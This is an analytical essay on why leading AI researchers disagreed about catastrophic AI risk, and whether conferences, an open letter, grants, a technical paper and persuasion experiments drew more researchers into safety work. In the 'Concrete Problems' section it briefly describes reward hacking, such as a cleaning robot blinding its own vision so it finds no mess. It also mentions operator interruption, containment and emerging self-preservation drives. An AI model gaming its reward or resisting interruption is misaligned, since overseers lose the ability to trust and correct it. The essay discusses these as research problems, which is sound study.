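LeCun shared the Turing Award with Bengio and Hinton, had the same expertise and saw the same chatbots, but he was not alarmed. *Cel mai citat cercetător din lume afirmă că a devenit mult mai*, a Romanian report by HotNews.ro on Bengio's January 2026 interview with Fortune, contrasts LeCun with the other two and says he thinks today's AI systems pose no catastrophic risk to humanity. So ChatGPT cannot fully explain why Bengio changed his mind.

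According to the host of a podcast quoted by GZERO Media, Bengio thinks that people exaggerate the split among scientists and that he and LeCun differ on the timeframe. The record suggests they also differed in their confidence that engineers would build in safeguards. LeCun kept his after hearing Russell's full case in a 2019 argument on Facebook, while Bengio came away from Russell's book that year with less. When the expected timeframe for advanced AI changed in 2023, Bengio had no other reason for reassurance, whereas LeCun still trusted the engineers. LeCun's verdict that the 2026 incidents were "totally preventable" relies on the same belief. Two cases cannot prove a pattern, but this reading explains why the same event changed Bengio's view and not LeCun's.

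Brooks had relied mainly on arguments about timing, and as of 2026 he had not publicly retracted any of them. Making the same comparison for Ng and Etzioni would require accounts as detailed as Bengio's.

Bengio thinks able colleagues disagree partly because of scientific habit. AI researchers are used to running experiments before they draw conclusions, and nobody has experience of machines cleverer than people. He told Lovely that some colleagues were uneasy because he could not simulate the future as climate scientists do. In the August account he borrows Allan Dafoe's distinction between caution in science and caution in decisions, and illustrates it with Fermi and Szilard. In 1939 Fermi put the chance of a nuclear chain reaction at about 10 percent and thought the conservative course was to play it down, while Szilard thought it was to assume the reaction would happen and take precautions.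 A machine learning researcher with Fermi's idea of caution could reject Bostrom's warning in good faith, by applying a standard that works very well for judging papers.

Bengio's current proposal owes something to the old critics. Etzioni said in 2014 that intelligence and autonomy are different things, and Bengio's nonprofit, LawZero, is trying to build an intelligent system that estimates what is true and has no goals of its own. Unlike Etzioni, Bengio also warns, in his questions and answers, that somebody could easily wrap such a system in a program that gives it goals. He now thinks that people using AI to seize power may be an even more likely disaster than people losing control of it.

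He told Wiblin that even a 1 percent chance of everyone dying was unacceptable to him, and that he might be wrong about the danger and hoped he was. LeCun guessed in 2019 that he would accept a risk of about 0.1 percent, so he would also refuse a 1 percent risk. They disagree more about how big the risk is than about how much risk is acceptable.

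## Did more researchers engage when the messenger, venue and wording changed?

Bengio read the case for AI risk in the words of a colleague he respected, and it hardly changed what he worked on. Starting in January 2015, the people who worried about AI tried something similar on the whole field. They got AI researchers to make the case, moved it from newspapers to conferences and journals, and stopped talking about demons. If presentation had been the main obstacle, many more researchers should have taken up the subject over the next two years. More did, but over the same period funding also became available, deep learning advanced quickly, and researchers gained problems they could work on.

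### A closed conference and an open letter

The Future of Life Institute, which Tegmark and others had founded the year before, held a conference in San Juan, Puerto Rico, from 2 to 5 January 2015. According to the institute's *AI safety conference in Puerto Rico* (2015), the organisers kept journalists out and let nobody share a participant's statements without permission, which would have suited anyone who disliked the headlines. Nine of the eleven people on the scientific committee worked in AI, including Russell, Google's research director Peter Norvig and the three founders of DeepMind.

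The programme also separated the parts of the argument. One morning the participants discussed how and when people might create human-level AI, and the organisers left questions about whether machines would have goals and what they would do for the afternoon. A researcher who objected to the timing could discuss that in the morning without having to address a machine uprising. Bostrom and Musk spoke in the afternoon, in a session called "Intelligence explosion: science or fiction?"

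The caption of the group photograph names 79 people. They include Dileep George, who told Popular Science about Hollywood and reality and who spoke in the morning session, but not Ng, LeCun, Bengio, Brooks or Etzioni. So the conference mostly gathered people already willing to discuss the subject, though they included the president of AAAI and several Google researchers.

The letter came out on 11 January. CSER's *Open Letter for Robust AI Research* (2015) counted over 70 AI scientists and safety researchers among the signatories that day. The letter's text, on the page of the Future of Life Institute's *Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence* (2015), is very mild. The signatories looked forward to what AI might do about disease and poverty, asked for research on avoiding "potential pitfalls", and described their aim as "our AI systems must do what we want them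 to do". They mentioned neither extinction nor superintelligence and gave no dates.

LeCun, Bengio, Etzioni, Hinton and George signed the letter. Etzioni had published his essay against the fear of AI only a month earlier. Ng and Brooks are not among the prominent signatories on the Institute's page, though either could be among the thousands of others. Bengio's signature is surprising because Krueger remembers him sending the laboratory an article that criticised the letter. Perhaps he liked the text but disliked the publicity around it.

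CSER's notice already named Hawking, Musk, Bostrom and Yudkowsky as signatories, so the critics who signed probably knew who else had. Their signatures are evidence against the idea that they avoided anything with Musk's or Bostrom's name on it.

The signatures are much weaker evidence that calm wording had won the critics over. Most of the dismissive remarks collected here date from after the letter, including LeCun's remark about a car without brakes and Etzioni's article on his survey. The signatories had also agreed to a much weaker claim than Bostrom's. A person can want AI systems to do what people want without thinking that the systems might otherwise kill everyone. The Institute had softened both the wording and the claim, and nobody can tell from the signatures which change made the letter acceptable.

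The signature totals are weak evidence of how many researchers engaged. Hundreds had signed by 14 January, according to the University of Washington's *UW's Calo, Weld advocate research for 'robust, beneficial' artificial intelligence* (2015). *AI Magazine*, which AAAI publishes, printed *Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence* (2015) among the letters in its winter issue and reported nearly 7,000 signatories. The Institute's page now shows 11,251. But the signatories included self-described filmmakers, students and health-care professionals as well as computer scientists, and the magazine gave no separate figure for people in AI.

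The same issue of the magazine carried the accompanying research priorities document, by Russell, Tegmark and Daniel Dewey of Bostrom's institute. It divided the technical work into verification (did we build the system right?), validity (did we build the right system?), security, and control (can we still correct it if we got it wrong?). It also covered law and economics, and Ryan Calo gave substantial input. Two years later, Calo complained that talk of a remote catastrophe was drawing attention from present harms, but that complaint would not have applied to this document, which dealt with both.

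The press changed its presentation of AI risk less than the letter did. *AI Leaders Sign Open Letter* (Galef, 2015) listed 13 outlets that had covered the letter, including CNET. CNET's story, *Artificial Intelligence Experts Sign Open Letter to Protect Mankind From Machines* (Statt, 2015), opened with a "sociopathic supercomputer that could enslave mankind" and described the letter as a pledge to keep AI from growing beyond human control, although the letter contains no pledge. A researcher who learned of the letter from the news that week saw AI risk presented much as before.

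### Musk's grants

On 15 January, CSER (2015) announced Musk's $10 million gift to the Institute, most of it for technical work on AI. The Institute asked for proposals and received almost 300. In July, *And the winners are…* (Tegmark, 2015) named 37 winning teams, roughly one applicant in eight. They were to share about $7 million over three years, or about $190,000 each. Open Philanthropy had added $1,186,000 to the roughly $6 million originally planned for the round.

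Applying for a grant takes far more effort than signing a letter, so the number of applicants is the best measure of engagement from 2015. Not all of them were AI researchers, because the programme also funded work in law, policy and economics. Still, the number is large for a subject that Bengio guessed had the attention of one machine learning researcher in a thousand.

Etzioni said he had never heard anybody say anything good about Musk, yet within months of Musk's speech likening AI to "summoning the demon", almost 300 teams applied for grants he funded. Academics will tolerate a lot in a funder, though, so the applications don't show that they thought well of him.

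It is harder to judge from the applications why people applied. Scientists often describe work they already wanted to do in whatever vocabulary a funder likes, and research on making software reliable would have fitted "robust and beneficial" easily. Someone who thought dangerous AI was a century away could apply honestly. Funding changes what researchers can afford to do, not the strength or tone of the argument, and it probably matters most to those who thought the subject reasonable but had better-paid things to work on.

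### Critics and worriers at NIPS

The symposium at NIPS in December 2015 took the argument to a conference that machine learning researchers were attending anyway. Its organisers, Adrian Weller, Michael Osborne and Murray Shanahan, had all attended the Puerto Rico conference. Krakovna, who helped them, describes three panels, on the near-term effects of AI, the time until general AI, and research priorities.

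LeCun compared the road to general AI to travelling through mountains in fog, where some peaks are visible and an unknown number are hidden. He repeated that advanced AI was unlikely to resemble people. Ng said that somebody should be working on long-term safety, though not him. Legg brought a list of topics:

- whether a system keeps its goals as it changes
- whether its operators can interrupt it
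- how to contain it in a sealed environment while they test it
- how to state thought experiments like those in *Superintelligence* formally

The liveliest technical disagreement was over interpretability, meaning how far people can understand why a system gives the answers it does. LeCun thought interpretability was mainly useful for making systems more robust, and that better transfer learning (applying what a system has learned on one task to another) would do this anyway without making them less effective. Percy Liang of Stanford replied that researchers have to be able to explain to everyone else what their systems are doing. Cynthia Dwork of Microsoft wanted a clearer definition of interpretability before anyone drew conclusions.

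The interviews of early 2015 had not produced this kind of engagement. LeCun was arguing about a research topic with people who wanted safety work, and he could do so without conceding anything about superintelligence. It is unclear whether the venue caused this, since the organisers had picked the speakers for their range of views. Krakovna doesn't mention anyone on the panels changing their mind, and she gives no figure for the audience.

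### Problems that a researcher could start on

Ng had complained that he did not know how to work on the problem productively. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, published in June 2016, gave the fullest answer to that complaint. Dario Amodei, Chris Olah, Jacob Steinhardt, Paul Christiano, John Schulman and Dan Mané, who worked at Google, OpenAI, Stanford and Berkeley, wrote the paper. Steinhardt and Christiano were graduate students when they appeared in the Puerto Rico photograph.

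They wrote about accidents, by which they meant harm that nobody intended and that comes from poor design. They argued that one could discuss these without bringing in superintelligent agents, which tended to make the discussion speculative. Their running example was a cleaning robot:

| Problem | What might go wrong with the robot |
|---|---|
| Side effects | It knocks over a vase because that is the quickest way across the room |
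| Reward hacking | It shuts off its own vision so that it finds no mess |
| Scalable oversight | It can't ask its owner about every object it might throw away |
| Safe exploration | It tries putting a wet mop in an electrical outlet |
| Distributional shift | It applies what it learned in an office to a factory floor |

Most of these ideas were not new. The side effects are Russell's unconstrained variables, and a program that blocks a river gauge to keep its score up is hacking its reward. But a student could now start work on the problems right away. For example, if a program divides 100 units of water between farms and a river, its designers can't list everything that might be harmed. They might instead subtract a penalty for any change the program makes to its surroundings, and a student could look for a penalty that works.

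Suppose the penalty is a fixed amount *p* for each unit taken from the river. If the farms get *F* units, the program's score is *F* − *pF*, or *F*(1 − *p*). When *p* is below 1, the program still takes all 100 units, and when *p* is above 1, it takes none. A penalty that grows with the square of the amount does better. With a score of *F* − *F*²/140, the best choice is *F* = 70, which leaves the river its 30 units. But choosing 140 required knowing how much water the river needed. Finding a penalty that works without this knowledge is a research problem, and people can test candidate penalties in simulation.

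If researchers took up safety work after 2016 because they now had problems to work on, then Ng's complaint that there was nothing useful to do was sincere, and the tone of the warnings mattered less. But "Concrete Problems in AI Safety" was also calm and technical and came from machine learning researchers, so it would also have satisfied anyone who objected to warnings from philosophers or in tweets.

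The 2016 survey can't show whether the paper led more researchers to engage, because hardly any respondent could have read it in time. The 2023 survey is more useful. By then researchers had had workable problems to study for seven years, and ChatGPT had been released. In that survey, 54 percent gave Russell's problem one of the two highest ratings for importance, up from 39 percent in 2016, but respondents still did not generally rate it above other problems to work on.

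### Several changes at once

It is hard to isolate the effect of presentation in 2015–2017 because the claim usually changed along with the speaker, venue or tone.

| Event | Who made the case | Weaker claim? | Problems to work on? | New money? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Puerto Rico, January 2015 | AI researchers, with Bostrom and Musk | No | Sought | Ten days later |
| Open letter, January 2015 | AI researchers, with many others | Yes | Yes, in the attached document | Four days later |
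| Grants, 2015 | The Institute | Yes | Applicants proposed their own | Yes |
| NIPS, December 2015 | AI researchers, with Bostrom | No | Some, from Legg | OpenAI launched at the same conference |
| *Concrete Problems*, June 2016 | AI researchers | Yes | Yes | No |

These examples don't show whether researchers engaged because of a better messenger, a milder message or a grant. The two events where the claim was not softened were also the ones with invited speakers.

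Deep learning was also advancing during these years. Attendance at NIPS almost doubled between 2014 and 2015, to nearly 4,000, and Krakovna came away with a "visceral sense" of how fast the field was moving. OpenAI announced its founding there with a promise to keep AI beneficial and $1 billion in pledges, far more than the Institute's $7 million. AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol three months later. These events weakened the timing objection, regardless of who argued for safety.

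Many new people were also entering the field. A student who first attended NIPS in 2015 had no earlier opinion to defend, and may have taken up safety research without anyone having changed their mind. The number of safety researchers could therefore have risen even if none of the early critics changed their views, and Ng, LeCun, Brooks and Etzioni largely did not.

A cleaner test would give comparable readers different versions of the case and then see what they think. Three studies come close.

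### Does the style of an essay matter?

Scott Alexander ran the largest of these experiments in 2016 on readers of his blog, Slate Star Codex. His *AI Persuasion Experiment* invited everyone to take part, especially people who thought the subject was stupid. The last digit of a reader's birth date determined which of five essays they got. Four made the case for AI risk in different ways: a popular introduction from the site Wait But Why, a draft of questions and answers by Alexander, a fairly academic piece by Lyle Cantor about Russell and Bostrom, and an essay by Michael Cohen. The fifth, a control, was an essay by the physicist Sean Carroll on whether we live in a simulation.

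*AI Persuasion Experiment Results*, on Slate Star Codex, reports a test of four essays about AI risk on more than 3,000 people. Alexander removed the writers' names, and 67 percent of readers had no idea who had written theirs. The main question was how concerned they were about AI risk, from 1 to 10. The average rose by half a point, and about two thirds of that rise remained a month later. All four essays did better than the control, but the differences between them were no larger than chance would produce.

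So the style hardly mattered to these readers, even though some of them hated particular essays. One stopped reading Cantor's when he told her what she was thinking and got it wrong. She also disliked his list of important people who were worried, because an outsider can't tell whether a writer has cherry-picked them.

The readers were very different from machine learning researchers. About 60 percent already knew the debate fairly well, and only 2 percent had never heard of it. Many liked Alexander, and a commenter suspected that some raised their scores out of politeness. Alexander had partly guarded against this by asking only about half of them for their opinions beforehand, so the rest had no earlier score to raise, but they still knew what he hoped to find.

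Before reading the essays, readers rated the likelihood of human-level AI by 2100 at 5.7 on average, and the likelihood of it becoming superintelligent within a year at 4.8. They gave higher ratings to a superintelligence turning hostile (6.4) and to it winning (6.8). Even people who enjoyed reading about AI risk were most doubtful about when human-level AI would arrive and how quickly it would become superintelligent. The essays changed both ratings by less than half a point.

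### What machine learning researchers liked to read

In a small pilot study, *What AI Safety Materials Do ML Researchers Find Compelling?*, Gates and Burns (2022) chose authors at random from three leading machine learning conferences. About 28 of them read or watched eight introductions to AI safety and rated how much they liked each one, how much they agreed with it and how informative it was. The table gives the combined ranking.

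| Rank | Introduction | Who made it |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | "More Is Different for AI" | Jacob Steinhardt, machine learning researcher |
| 2 | "Researcher Perceptions of Current and Future AI" | Vael Gates, who had interviewed AI researchers |
| 3 | "Why I Think More NLP Researchers Should Engage with AI Safety Concerns" | Sam Bowman, language-processing researcher |
| 4 | "Frequent arguments about alignment" | John Schulman, machine learning researcher |
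| 5 | "Of Myths and Moonshine" | Stuart Russell |
| 6 | "Current work in AI Alignment" | Paul Christiano, AI safety researcher |
| 7 | "Why alignment could be hard with modern deep learning" | Ajeya Cotra, analyst at a charitable funder |
| 8 | "Existential Risk from Power-Seeking AI" | Joe Carlsmith, philosopher |

Gates reports that, in written comments, the researchers repeatedly asked to hear from AI researchers. They disliked philosophical approaches and an emphasis on fear or on existential risk, and wanted less speculation and more empirical evidence. Asking for AI researchers is about credentials, and disliking the emphasis on fear is about tone. Asking for evidence is an objection to substance, since a better speaker with no evidence would not satisfy it.

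Commenters on the study pointed out a serious difficulty with taking the ranking as good support for the view that researchers respond better to a case made by colleagues in technical language. The introductions differed in what they claimed as well as in how they claimed it, just as the open letter differed from Bostrom's book. Steinhardt's posts, which ranked first, spend little time on AI risk, while Carlsmith's talk, which ranked last, is about extinction throughout. One commenter thought a typical researcher would read Steinhardt and go on with his career as before, but would come away from Gates's talk knowing that the field existed and what worried the people in it. The study didn't measure whether anyone had changed their mind.

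The study had other weaknesses. The researchers all read the pieces in the same order, beginning with Russell and Bowman, and could see the writers' names. They had not yet been paid and knew that Gates and Burns supported safety work, although Gates noted that the researchers were happy to be critical. Nobody had tested the differences in scores for statistical significance, and a commenter found that the gap between the top two likeability scores, 5.7 and 5.4 out of 7, was well within chance. Differences between the top and bottom of the list were larger.

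Another commenter proposed the experiment that would have best tested this question, which was to keep the texts the same but swap the writers' names, so that some readers would think a famous machine learning researcher had written Cotra's essay. Gates replied that they probably lacked the time, money and access to researchers to do it, but thought the importance of status was "pretty true" anyway. One result in the study counts against this, since Gates is not an AI researcher and Gates's talk came second. However, the talk was about what AI researchers think, so it may have benefited from their status.

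### Did the unworried know the arguments?

MIRI claimed in 2015 that most researchers were dismissing an argument they had never read. Severin Field, then a fellow of an AI safety programme in Cambridge, found some support for this in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025). He emailed 1,090 people, most of whom had published at the conference formerly called NIPS, to ask how well they knew several terms from machine learning and AI safety, and 111 answered.

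He writes in his abstract that only 21 percent had heard of instrumental convergence, Bostrom's thesis that agents with very different goals will want some of the same things, but in his results 21 percent is the share who knew it well or fairly well. Another 63 percent had never heard of it or had only heard the name, and among academics the figure was 70 percent. That is striking ignorance of one of Bostrom's five steps a decade after the book. But people can hold the idea without knowing the term, and 51 percent agreed that drives for self-preservation and control would emerge in sufficiently advanced AI, which is roughly what the thesis predicts.

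The people least worried about AI risk were also the least familiar with AI safety terms. Among people familiar with scalable oversight, 15 percent agreed that "we can always just turn off our AIs if they behave badly", compared with 41 percent of the rest. Among those who knew instrumental convergence, 29 percent expected future AI to be a tool without goals of its own, compared with 41 percent of those who didn't. Field suggests that scepticism may come more from unfamiliarity than from disagreement.

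The figures give this only modest support. The correlation between knowing about instrumental convergence and thinking that people overstate catastrophic risk was −0.23, so familiarity accounts for about 5 percent of the variation in opinion. The sample also includes several safety researchers, at most about ten, most of them from Field's own fellowship. They knew the terms and were worried, as expected of people who had chosen that work, and a group that size can produce much of a weak correlation. Of those who knew about instrumental convergence, 29 percent still thought future AI would be a mere tool.

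Causation may also run the other way, as it seems to have for Bengio. Of Field's respondents, 42 percent agreed that AGI was "too far away to be worth worrying about", and 77 percent agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks. If the same people answered both questions, at least 19 percent agreed with both. Many researchers in 2016 had similarly accepted Russell's problem but preferred to work on something else.

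Field also ran an experiment in which he asked people for their opinions on nine statements before and after a short, randomly assigned reading. The readings were a passage from Russell's "Of Myths and Moonshine", Bill Joy's old warning about technology in general, a vivid scenario by former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner, and, as a control, a news article about AI that didn't mention existential risk. People found Russell's the most convincing. Whichever text they read, their opinions moved slightly towards concern, but too little to distinguish from chance.

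If ignorance were the whole explanation, supplying the argument should have had a larger effect, though nobody becomes familiar with a subject in five minutes. The study was also too small to detect an effect as modest as the one in Alexander's experiment, since only 87 people got past the reading, about 22 for each text.

Two studies besides the 2016 survey have presented Russell's 2014 essay to researchers. It ranked fifth of eight in the 2022 study and first of four in Field's, so its reception seems to depend on what researchers compare it with. Only Field measured whether it changed their opinions.

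One of Field's respondents, after reading a text about rapid progress, complained that anyone with a scientific brain knows better than to extrapolate from a graph. Another, asked for the biggest misconception about catastrophic risk, wrote that "Intelligence and Autonomy are orthogonal" and that current language models have no objectives of their own. Etzioni wrote nearly the same thing in 2014.
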